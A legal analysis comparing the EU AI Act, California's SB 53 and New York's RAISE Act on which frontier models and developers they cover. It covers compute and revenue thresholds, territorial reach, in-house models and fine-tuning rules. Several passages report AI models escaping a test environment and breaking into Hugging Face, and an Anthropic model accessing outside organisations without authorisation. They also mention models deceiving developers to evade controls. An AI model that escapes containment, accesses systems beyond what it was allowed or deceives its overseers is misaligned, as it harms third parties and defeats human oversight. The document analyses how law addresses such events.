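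The scientific panel held its first meeting only recently, according to the press release, so for most of the first year after the duties began, a designation could realistically have come only from the Commission itself. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, on how well people can monitor models, and on AI systems that improve themselves. The Commission's account of the panel, last updated on 5 November, doesn't mention a qualified alert.

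This is better evidence about designations than about rebuttals. Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish its decisions on providers' arguments, so it could have accepted some without the public knowing. A provider that succeeded would have little reason to announce that its model was not among the most advanced. A designation would be easier to notice, because the model would belong on the public list.

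Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information, but sets no deadline for publication. A model belongs to the class once it meets the condition for systemic risk, whether or not it is listed. Until the Commission publishes the list, the public and the businesses that build products on these models have to work out from estimates of training compute which ones the heaviest duties cover.

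ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act is easy to confuse with a systemic-risk classification under the AI Act, but it covers a service that OpenAI runs and doesn't classify any of the models behind it. The Digital Services Act is a separate law that imposes its strictest duties on the online services with the most users in the EU. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, as it announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) puts the number of people using ChatGPT's search function at 159.1 million.

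Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office supervises AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online search engine, and national authorities have only a supporting role. Designating ChatGPT as such a search engine under the Digital Services Act can therefore affect who enforces the AI Act's rules for ChatGPT as a product. It does not affect whether OpenAI's models are classed as systemic-risk models, which still depends on Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act.

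## The compute and revenue tests in California and New York

Neither California nor New York has a designation power like the Commission's, so only training compute can bring a developer under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Revenue then determines how much the law requires of that developer.

### Four definitions

New York copied its definitions from California almost word for word. In both acts, a foundation model is one that learned from broad data, that its developer built to give general rather than specialised output, and that people can adapt to many different tasks. This is close to the EU's idea of a general-purpose model and would also exclude narrow models. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

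A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. In the New York State Senate's text, "person" means an individual, a company or another nongovernmental organisation, so a government agency can't be a frontier developer there. SB 53 doesn't define "person". The status seems to be permanent in both states, because a company that trained one frontier model and then went back to small ones is still a person who "has trained" a frontier model, though it would have no new releases to report.

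A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

### What each tier has to do

The table divides the duties by tier. It draws on the New York text and on the copy of California's act in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

| | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
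|---|---|---|
| Published documents | A short transparency report with each new or substantially changed frontier model | A frontier AI framework, with a review at least once a year; summaries of risk assessments in each transparency report |
| Safety incidents | A report to the state, and a warning to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Nothing extra |
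| Public statements | Nothing materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk | Nothing materially false or misleading about compliance with the framework |
| In-house use | Nothing specific | Regular summaries of risk assessments, sent to the state |
| Safety staff (California) | No retaliation against those who report serious dangers or violations | An anonymous internal channel for reports |
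| Registration (New York) | None | A disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years, and a share of the oversight office's costs |
| State fines | None | California: up to $1 million per violation. New York: up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one, plus $1,000 a day for failing to register |

Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model also counts if it results in death or injury. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

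New York's fines, like California's, apply only to large developers. California's whistleblower rules also bind smaller developers in practice, because employees can enforce them in court. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Private parties can't sue under New York's act.

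### The revenue test, part by part

Gross revenue is the money a business takes in before subtracting costs. A laboratory that sells $600 million of subscriptions and spends $3 billion on chips and salaries exceeds the revenue threshold despite its loss. Money from investors is not revenue, so a laboratory can raise billions and still have no revenue.

Both acts count all of a developer's gross revenue, including income from products other than AI, such as advertising or cars, and from sales outside the state. The acts don't define gross revenue any further or name an accounting standard, so it isn't obvious, for example, whether a developer that sells its model through another company's cloud service should count the full price that customers pay or only its own share.

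Affiliates are persons "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, directly or through intermediaries. Parents, subsidiaries and sister companies count. The acts set no ownership percentage for control, but a minority investor that can't direct the developer presumably isn't an affiliate. The distinction matters for AI laboratories that have taken very large investments from technology companies without becoming their subsidiaries.

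The preceding calendar year runs from January to December, whatever financial year the company uses. The "annualised" revenue that AI companies often announce doesn't count, because it is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A company that took in $50 million in December has annualised revenue of $600 million, but if it took in only $320 million over the whole year, it won't count as a large developer in January.

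The total has to be more than $500 million, so a developer with exactly that amount stays in the lower tier. Neither act adjusts the figure for inflation.

### Two worked examples

Suppose a frontier developer had $300 million in revenue in 2026, and its parent, which has no revenue of its own, also owns a software company that had $250 million. Together they had $550 million, so the developer counts as large in 2027, even though neither company reaches the threshold alone and the software company has nothing to do with AI. The duties apply to the developer, and the software company has none unless it trains a frontier model itself.

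The result is less certain if the two companies do business with each other. Suppose $60 million of the software company's revenue came from renting servers to the developer. The parent's consolidated accounts would exclude that payment, leaving $490 million, which is below the $500 million threshold. The acts count the revenue the companies "collectively" had but don't specify how to treat such payments. The developer would have a reasonable argument for the lower figure, but it would be safer for the company to assume that it counts as a large developer.

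If the software company owned only a tenth of the developer's shares and didn't control the developer, its revenue wouldn't count, and the total would be $300 million.

The second example is a laboratory that has already trained a frontier model. Its revenue is $200 million in 2025, passes $500 million for the first time in 2026 to reach $700 million, and falls to $450 million in 2027.

| Year | Revenue that counts | Tier |
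|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $200 million (2025) | Frontier developer |
| 2027 | $700 million (2026) | Large frontier developer |
| 2028 | $450 million (2027) | Frontier developer |

Even if the laboratory passes $500 million in revenue in October 2026, it has only the lighter duties in California until the end of the year. A new frontier model released in December needs only the short transparency report, while one released in January also needs summaries of the laboratory's risk assessments. From 1 January 2027, the laboratory must also have a published framework that applies to all its frontier models, including any released earlier.

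The RAISE Act's duties begin on the same day, so the laboratory needs a disclosure statement on file to keep operating its model in New York. Neither act gives a newly large developer a grace period, so one that crosses the threshold in late December may have to comply before it has closed its books for the year.

### Revenue doesn't decide who is covered

Most of the duties, and all of the fines, apply only to large developers, but the remaining duties also cover smaller frontier developers. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* correctly states that some provisions of California's act apply to every frontier developer and most apply only to large ones. The law firm Akerman wrote that Illinois's similar act applies only to "large frontier" developers, but that act also requires smaller frontier developers to publish transparency reports and report incidents.

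Revenue does not affect whether a company is a frontier developer. A laboratory with no revenue is one if it has trained a foundation model with 2 × 10^26 operations, but a retailer with $50 billion in revenue that has trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier developer and has no duties under either act.

SB 53's history may have added to the confusion, because for part of 2025 coverage under the bill did depend on its revenue test.

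### How the states arrived at the test

Senator Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, used a different financial test. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The cost condition would have made little difference in 2024. Scaling up the Commission's cost estimate suggests that a run of 10^26 operations would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so almost any model over the compute threshold would also have been over the cost threshold. As computing became cheaper, the cost condition would have started to exclude some models.

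In his veto message, Governor Newsom objected to the bill's focus on the most expensive models. He thought that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by academics and policy experts. Its final report in June 2025 became the basis for SB 53.

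When SB 53 came before the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2025, its only test was compute. The committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to avoid overburdening smaller startups, according to its analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The bill had only one tier then, so a developer below the threshold would have had no duties, however much compute it had used.

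Amendments dated 5 September raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and created the two tiers, restoring some duties for developers below the threshold. The committee's analysis for an 11 September hearing, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), explains that this allowed stricter obligations for better-resourced developers while keeping basic ones for the rest. It lists the higher revenue figure among several changes that responded to the bill's opponents. Lawmakers also removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold.

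New York's bill started closer to SB 1047. The RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 combined the 10^26 threshold with compute costs of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amendment that Governor Hochul negotiated replaced this test with California's definitions. Lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, and it passed the second chamber on 11 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

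### What New York does differently

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state, to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power for research in the state. SB 53 has no such exemption.

The revenue test counts all of an institution's income, including tuition fees and payments for medical care. A private university with a teaching hospital can easily take in more than $500 million a year, so if one in California trained a frontier model, it could become a large frontier developer. For now the problem is mostly theoretical, since universities have far less computing power than the leading companies.

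The New York exemption doesn't cover universities in other states, and a New York university that trained a frontier model for a commercial product would probably not qualify.

Some differences affect only large developers. New York asks them to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in their frameworks, while California asks how they "approach" it. In California, a large developer can choose another reasonable schedule for its summaries of in-house risk assessments by informing the state, while in New York the oversight office has to agree. The New York act also applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

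### Is revenue the right measure?

The main argument for a revenue test is that it spares small firms. In SB 53's findings, the California legislature said it wanted to track the most advanced AI "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Anthropic, the developer of Claude, supported the bill partly for this reason, writing that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models and shouldn't carry unnecessary burdens.

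But the compute test already excludes most small companies. A firm that has trained a frontier model has usually spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computing power, and writing a framework and assessing the model's risks would cost little by comparison. The argument for the revenue test will become stronger if computing gets much cheaper. If training with 10^26 operations one day costs $20 million, fairly ordinary startups will cross the compute threshold, and the revenue test will spare them the heavier duties.

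Revenue is also easier to establish than training costs. Companies already calculate their revenue, and listed companies publish it. To calculate training costs, a developer has to decide how to allocate the cost of chips that it owns and uses for many things.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, wanted SB 53 to focus on the risk of a model instead of the size of its developer. In a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted, they quoted the governor's Working Group, which had found thresholds based on developers' properties "generally undesirable". The Working Group feared that such thresholds would miss small companies with powerful models, such as China's DeepSeek, and cover large companies from other industries that were only exploring AI.

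The compute test should exclude large companies that are only exploring AI, since they are unlikely to train a frontier model. DeepSeek is also an awkward example, because outside estimates put the training compute of its best-known models of early 2025 well below 10^26 operations. SB 53 would not have covered those models regardless of its revenue test. The letter also described the bill as applying only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, which left out the lower tier of developers below that threshold.

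A well-funded laboratory with no sales is a more serious problem for the revenue test. It could train one of the most powerful models in the world and use it only for its own research. It wouldn't have to write a framework or send the state summaries of the risks from in-house use, because those duties apply only to large developers. Nor would it have to publish a transparency report, because it hasn't released anything. It would still have to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements, and in California it couldn't punish safety staff for speaking up. But the state might learn nothing about the model's risks until something had gone wrong.

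Defenders of the test can reply that if a rich company controls the laboratory, that company's revenue counts, and that a laboratory with a powerful model will probably start selling it and move into the upper tier. But a laboratory that launches its first product in January 2027 and takes in $2 billion that year remains in the lower tier until January 2028.

The California legislature found in SB 53 that smaller companies' foundation models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

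A test based on spending, like those in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, would cover most of these cases, because someone has to pay for the computing power whether or not the laboratory sells anything. Spending on training is also a better guide than sales to what a laboratory may be able to build. Revenue is easier to check, but that seems a weak reason to exempt a laboratory with billions of dollars from assessing its own model.

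### Illinois and Congress reuse the definitions

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed a third state law of this kind, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that one chamber passed to the other, uses the same 10^26 and $500 million thresholds. Its definitions of a foundation model, a frontier model and a large frontier developer match California's in substance, and it has the same two tiers, so a developer would normally fall in the same tier in both states. That version's audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

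A discussion draft in Congress would cover fewer developers than the state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it on 4 June 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft (U.S. House of Representatives, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026) keeps the 10^26 threshold for frontier models and the $500 million line for large frontier developers. But it counts a company as a frontier developer only if the company and its affiliates had more than $50 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* identifies this as one of the draft's important departures from the state laws.

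Under the draft, whether a developer was covered at all would depend on revenue. A laboratory with no sales and no affiliates with revenue would have no duties as a frontier developer, however powerful its model. Since the draft would also have preempted the state laws, the laboratory could have lost its state duties without gaining federal ones.

The draft also defines an affiliate more narrowly. It refers only to control "through an intermediary", while the state laws include direct control. Read literally, the draft's definition leaves out a parent company that owns a laboratory directly. This is probably a drafting mistake, but it could put a laboratory owned by a very rich company in the lower tier or exclude it altogether.

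Obernolte and Trahan have since introduced a narrower bill, which Obernolte's office calls the FRONTIER Act. It takes up one part of the draft and would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

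## Where a model must be released or used for each law to apply

Even if a model was trained with enough compute, the EU AI Act does not cover it if nobody has supplied it in the EU, and the RAISE Act does not cover it if it has no connection with New York. SB 53 does not specify a similar link to California. The hardest cases are models that a company uses only in-house. One such model took part in a break-in at another company in July 2026.

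### Placing a model on the EU market

The EU AI Act applies to providers that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever they are based (*Article 2*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). "Placing on the market" means making a model available in the EU for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The law firm Weil explains in *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?* that the provider has to make the model available to others in the EU.

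Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider can place a model on the market by, for example, offering it through a cloud service or programming interface, uploading it to a public site for download, or copying it onto a customer's own machines. Building the model into a chatbot or mobile app that people in the EU can use also counts, so a developer with such a chatbot is a provider even if it never offers the model separately.

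The EU AI Act applies to developers that place a model on the EU market, wherever they trained it. A company with all its staff and computers in Texas has done so once people in Germany can use its chatbot. A Paris laboratory that sells its model only in Japan has no duties for that model as a provider. For AI systems, the finished products built on models, the act also covers foreign companies if people use the system's output in the EU. Article 2 has no matching rule for models.

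### Companies with no European office

A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market, although some open-source releases are exempt. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the representative must verify that the provider has complied with the act. Under Article 54, the representative must also keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years and answer the AI Office's requests. If it has reason to believe the provider is breaking the act, it must give up the role and tell the AI Office why.

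The AI Office therefore has a contact inside the EU, but the provider keeps its own duties. The Commission might struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in Europe. The Commission's power to have a model withdrawn from the EU market is probably a more serious threat to such a company, at least if it has many European customers.

### When another firm brings the model in

Suppose a California lab with no European customers of its own licenses its model to a Canadian software company, which builds it into an accounting program and sells the program in Germany. Under the Commission's guidelines, the model reaches the EU market when the program does, and the lab is the model's provider unless it has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". If it has, the Canadian company is the provider instead.

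The exclusion has to cover the model's distribution and use in the EU, including its integration into systems intended for the EU. A licence would probably not be enough if it barred European companies from using the model but let American companies build it into products for European customers.

The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the guidelines don't specify how a developer should declare the exclusion. An explicit term in every licence seems the minimum. A developer that also offers the model online would be wise to block users in the EU, because the exclusion would hardly be unequivocal if the developer knowingly accepted customers there.

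A developer that says nothing about the EU risks missing the deadline for appointing a representative. The laboratory in the example should have appointed one before the accounting program went on sale in Germany, but the Canadian company chose the date and may not have told the laboratory.

If the laboratory has excluded the EU, the Canadian company has to document a model that it didn't train and summarise training data that it may never have seen. If the model took more than 10^25 operations to train, the company also has the duties for systemic-risk models. It could hardly do this without the laboratory's help, and a laboratory that wants to stay out of the EU has little reason to help. In practice, a clear exclusion may therefore keep the model out of European products.

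### Extra time for older models

Article 111 gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for any model they first released in the EU before 2 August 2025. A model released in the United States in June 2025 but not in the EU until September doesn't get the extra time.

The extension is less straightforward for updated versions. The law firm Simmons & Simmons describes two clear cases in *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*. The original model and the modified version both get the extension if both were on the market before the cut-off date, and neither gets it if both came later.

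It is less clear whether an older model keeps the extension when its own provider updates it after the cut-off date. The Commission treats later training by the same provider as part of the same model, which suggests that the new version does keep it. A provider could then keep training a model first released in 2024, sell each version under a new name and claim extra time for all of them until August 2027. The Commission may well resist that conclusion, but it follows from the Commission's own definition of a model. A new large pre-training run by the provider produces a new model, which gets no extension.

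Neither state act gives older models a similar extension.

### Does SB 53 require a link to California?

SB 53 does not require a developer to be based in California, or a model to have been trained, sold or used there. Gluck lists this as one difference from New York's act, and notes that Governor Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint beyond the state's borders. Newsom's hope that other governments would copy the law does not affect whom it binds.

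Read literally, SB 53 would make a company in Seoul a frontier developer even if it had never offered its model in America. That would be very hard to enforce, because California's courts can hear a case only if the defendant has some connection to the state. They also presume that a state law doesn't govern conduct outside the state unless the legislature clearly intended it to.

These limits don't exempt a developer headquartered in California, and they probably don't exempt a developer elsewhere that sells its model to Californians. But a Texas company with Californian customers might argue that California has no authority over models it uses only in Texas, and the text of SB 53 doesn't settle whether that is correct.

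### What counts as a link to New York

The RAISE Act covers a frontier model only if someone develops, deploys or operates it "in whole or in part" in New York.

New York took its definition of "deploy" from California. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, unless the main purpose is for the third party to help develop or evaluate it. A chatbot that New Yorkers can use meets this definition wherever its servers are.

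The other two links are vaguer. A model is presumably developed partly in New York if a team in Manhattan does some of its fine-tuning, but the act sets no minimum share of the work. A company that runs a model in a New York data centre is operating it in the state. The words "in part" suggest that the same is true of a company whose New York employees use a model that runs on computers in Oregon, but this is less clear.

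New York's test is broader than the EU's in one respect, because developing the model in New York is enough to meet it. The table applies all three laws to hypothetical models, each trained with more than 10^26 operations.

| Model | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in Texas, sold worldwide | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Trained in Paris, sold only in Japan | Not covered | Covered on a literal reading, but hard to enforce | Not covered |
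| Trained in New York, sold only in Canada | Not covered, unless a buyer brings it into the EU | Covered on a literal reading, but hard to enforce | Covered |
| Trained in California, used only by the developer's staff there | Disputed | Covered | Not covered |

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills in-house when they escaped the test environment and broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) describe the incident in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* and report that OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office. OpenAI's technical report found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". Andrš (2026) quotes this finding in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* and asks whether the EU AI Act applies to models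 that a company deploys only internally.

The AI Office has since sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. They concern the Hugging Face incident and another in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews's reporting. The AI Office had decided the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

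These requests don't show that the act covers unreleased models, because OpenAI and Anthropic both have other models on the EU market and the AI Office can question them about their security anyway. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised doubts about whether the act covers models that escape from testing, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers contest the act's reach.

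Bastians and Herbosch conclude that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the EU AI Act but that future incidents may not be. According to Tech Policy Press, the agent that broke into Hugging Face ran on two OpenAI models. If one of them was already on the EU market, OpenAI had duties for that model whether or not the other was too. It would be less clear whether the act covers an incident that involved only unreleased models.

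### The case that the EU act covers in-house models

Recital 97 provides the strongest support for applying the EU AI Act to systemic-risk models that are used only internally. It exempts a provider's own model from the act's duties when the provider uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. But it adds that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission also states in a set of questions and answers that the exemption for internal use isn't available for these models.

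In its guidelines, the Commission also treats a company as placing a model on the market if the company uses it internally in processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Andrš notes that AI companies have described their systems as heavily involved in AI research and development. If a laboratory depends on an unreleased model to write the software behind a chatbot it sells in Europe, the Commission could reasonably call that use essential.

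Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, a list of the AI safety organisation's publications, summarises a memorandum with four readings of Article 2 under which the act could cover internal deployment. One relies on the term "putting into service", which includes supplying an AI system for a company's own use in the EU. If a developer builds its model into a coding assistant for its own engineers, some of whom work in Dublin, it has arguably put that assistant into service in the EU. Under the recital, the model inside would then count as placed on the market.

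The EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Apollo Research reads this exclusion as covering only work before any deployment, internal or external, so it would end once a company's engineers start using its AI assistant for their ordinary work. Apollo accepts that some uncertainty remains for general-purpose models, as opposed to the systems built on them.

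The Commission also defines a model broadly, so if an in-house research model comes from the same pre-training run as a released one, it could treat the two as a single model that is already on the market.

### The case that research before release is exempt

The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". An excluded model can't be a systemic-risk model either, so the recital's statement that systemic-risk models are "always" covered wouldn't apply to it.

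In Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese article on the AI Office's first requests for information, Zhang Ying argues that the definition of a provider also requires a company to place a model on the market, and that a company that only uses its own model hasn't supplied it to anyone in the ordinary sense. Zhang concludes that the duties to document, evaluate and secure a model, and to report serious incidents, all depend on the provider having released it, and sees this as a gap in the law.

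The exclusion for testing before release fits the Hugging Face incident well, because OpenAI's models escaped during an internal test. The exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, whereas these models reached real systems by escaping. Article 2 also excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, which would be less help to a company whose research model also does commercial work.

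Two further points favour the companies. The Court of Justice has held that a recital can help to interpret an article but can't override it. Apollo's argument about putting a system into service also applies only if the company uses the system in the EU. A model that only engineers in San Francisco use has no obvious link to the EU market, unless their work with it is essential to a product sold there.

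The companies have the better argument for a model that is still being tested, since the exclusion is in the articles themselves. The Commission's position becomes much stronger once a company has relied on a model for months to build or run products it sells in Europe, because that use is hard to describe as prototyping. The status of OpenAI's research model would therefore depend on what else the company used it for, and where.

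Exempting every unreleased model would also have the odd result that a company could keep its most capable model in-house for years without assessing its risks under the act, and release only weaker ones. Such an exemption would fit awkwardly with the duty to notify the Commission before training ends, although companies can reply that this duty is meant for models they plan to release.

Lawmakers haven't settled the question. The Digital Omnibus of July 2026, as published by EUR-Lex, left the relevant definitions and exclusions unchanged. The Commission could explain its position in revised guidelines, but only the Court of Justice can decide what the act means. The Hugging Face incident may not lead to a court ruling, partly because it happened shortly before the Commission could impose fines.

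### In-house models in California and New York

The two state acts avoid most of this dispute because a developer's status depends on training a frontier model, not on releasing it. Their definition of catastrophic risk also expressly includes risks from developing, storing, using or deploying a model.

Only the transparency report depends on deployment. A large frontier developer's framework must cover in-house use and describe how the developer protects the weights of unreleased models. Reports of critical safety incidents must state whether the incident involved internal use.

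New York's territorial test makes its rules narrower in practice. If a company trains a model in California and only its staff there use it, the model has no link to New York, so the company doesn't have to give the state a summary of the model's risks. The model would have that link if engineers in a Manhattan office worked on it.

OpenAI may not have had to report the Hugging Face incident to California, even if its research model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. A loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury, and accounts of the incident describe a break-in to computer systems, with no mention of either.

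The incident might still qualify under the rule on models that deceive their developer, but it is debatable whether a cybersecurity evaluation falls under that rule's exception for tests. If it doesn't qualify, California would probably have to rely on the developer's regular summaries, which would include the incident only if the developer considered it relevant to catastrophic risk.

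## When a company that fine-tunes someone else's model is covered

Many companies take a model that another developer trained and train it further, for example to make it better at writing software. In the EU, such a company (a "downstream modifier") takes on a provider's duties for the new version only if it adds a great deal of training. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are harder to apply because they don't make clear whether the modifier must count the computation the original developer used.

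### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider, so the European Commission set out a test in its guidelines. The company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

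The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same fine-tuning takes more computation on a bigger model. By the 6 × P × D shortcut, with P parameters and D tokens, the comparison is simple. Suppose a modifier trains on A additional tokens. Fine-tuning normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so P cancels out of the comparison:

(6 × P × A) / (6 × P × D) = A / D

For ordinary training, then, a modifier becomes a provider when it uses more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. If the original developer used 15 trillion, the modifier would need more than 5 trillion. A company that fine-tunes a model on its customers' emails will use a tiny fraction of that. The European Commission says in its FAQ that it expects modifiers to become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", though in its guidelines it expects more of them to do so as companies use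 more computation for modifications.

If the original model isn't a systemic-risk model, the comparison includes only computation that directly updates the parameters. If it is, the modifier must use the broader count, which also includes computation used to generate private training data.

### When the modifier can't find out the original figure

If a modifier can't be expected to know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it either, the guidelines replace the one-third line with a fixed amount:

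- a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, if the original is a systemic-risk model
- a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 operations, if it is any other general-purpose model.

The first amount is a hundred times the second, so the modifier has to know whether the original is a systemic-risk model. Without a public list of such models, it may have to ask the original provider, or work out for itself whether training the original took more than 10^25 operations. A modifier that can work this out can often estimate the original's training compute well enough not to need a substitute figure.

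### How firm the one-third line is

The law firm Freshfields reads the guidelines as assuming that a modification is significant if it uses more than one third of the original compute. The guidelines are less clear about small modifications with large effects. A company could use a tiny fraction of that compute to strip the safety training out of a powerful downloadable model, and the result might pose much more systemic risk. That would seem to meet the underlying test of a significant change. But in the Commission's FAQ, the one-third figure is the test itself, so a company that stays below it can reasonably assume that it isn't a provider.

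It can also be hard to tell who modified a model. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service, where the customer supplies the examples and the developer runs the training and keeps the weights. According to the guidelines, control over the weights may be an important factor here. If the Commission decides that the original provider made the change, the training counts as the provider's work on its own model. The one-third rule doesn't apply to such work, as the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligations for GPAI Models* (2025) points out.

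### Which duties the modifier takes on

A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has the lighter duties for general-purpose models, and most of them apply only to its own work. It must document the modification, and its copyright policy and training data summary need to cover only the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must appoint an authorised representative. The original provider keeps its own duties, so both companies may have to comply (Slaughter and May, *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*).

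If the original model was a systemic-risk model and the modifier has become the provider of the new version, the Commission presumes that the new version also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on all the duties for systemic-risk models.

Orrick describes a modifier's duties as limited to the modification. The guidelines state that limit only for the documentation, copyright and training-data duties, not for the systemic-risk duties. Limiting the systemic-risk duties this way would be hard, since a company can't test a model for dangerous abilities by looking only at what its own training added.

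A company that modifies a model can also turn it into a systemic-risk model. It has to count the computation that produced the original weights, so the total can exceed 10^25 floating-point operations even if neither company's share does.

### Three cases under the EU rule

**(a) A small addition to a very large model.** A company adds 5 × 10^24 operations to a model trained with 2 × 10^26. That is 2.5% of the original compute, below the one-third threshold of 6.7 × 10^25 operations, so the company doesn't become a provider. It has no duties for the model, even though it added half the compute at which a new model is presumed to pose a systemic risk. The original provider still has all its duties for the original model.

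**(b) A large addition to a smaller model.** A company adds 8 × 10^24 operations to a model trained with 3 × 10^24. One third of the original model's training compute is 10^24, and the company has used eight times that, so it is the provider of a new model. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, which puts the new model above the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25, although the original was below it. The total passes the threshold when the company's own training reaches 7 × 10^24. The company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that this will happen, which it could probably work out before it starts training.

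This case is harder if the company doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model. The company is a provider under the substitute threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 operations, but the guidelines give no substitute for the total. An original model below the threshold could have taken up to 10^25 operations to train, so the total could be anywhere from just over 8 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25. The company would have to estimate the original model's compute from whatever the developer has published about its parameters and training data.

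**(c) An addition to a systemic-risk model of unknown compute.** A company adds 4 × 10^24 operations to a systemic-risk model and can neither learn nor estimate the original compute. The addition exceeds the substitute threshold of 3.3 × 10^24, so the company becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model, with all the heavier duties. If the company had known that the original took 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would have been one third of that, or about 1.7 × 10^26. The addition, at 0.8% of the original, would have been below the threshold, and the company would have had no duties.

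The company in case (c) therefore has good reason to look for evidence of how much compute the original model took, and a rough estimate should be enough. Its 4 × 10^24 operations are a third of 1.2 × 10^25, so it does not exceed the one-third threshold if it can show that the original took at least that much. Most of the leading models of 2026 probably took far more, so a modifier that looks for evidence should seldom need the substitute.

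The one-third rule also leaves a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^24 operations and the modifier adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, the same as in case (b), but the addition is only 22% of the original, so the modifier isn't a provider. The original provider isn't responsible for training that someone else did, so nobody has the systemic-risk duties for the modified model unless the Commission treats the change as significant for some other reason. This can happen whenever the original took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations.

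### Two readings of the state acts

California and New York have no one-third rule. Under both acts, a model's total computing power includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Lawyers can read this wording in two ways when one company trained the original model and another fine-tuned it.

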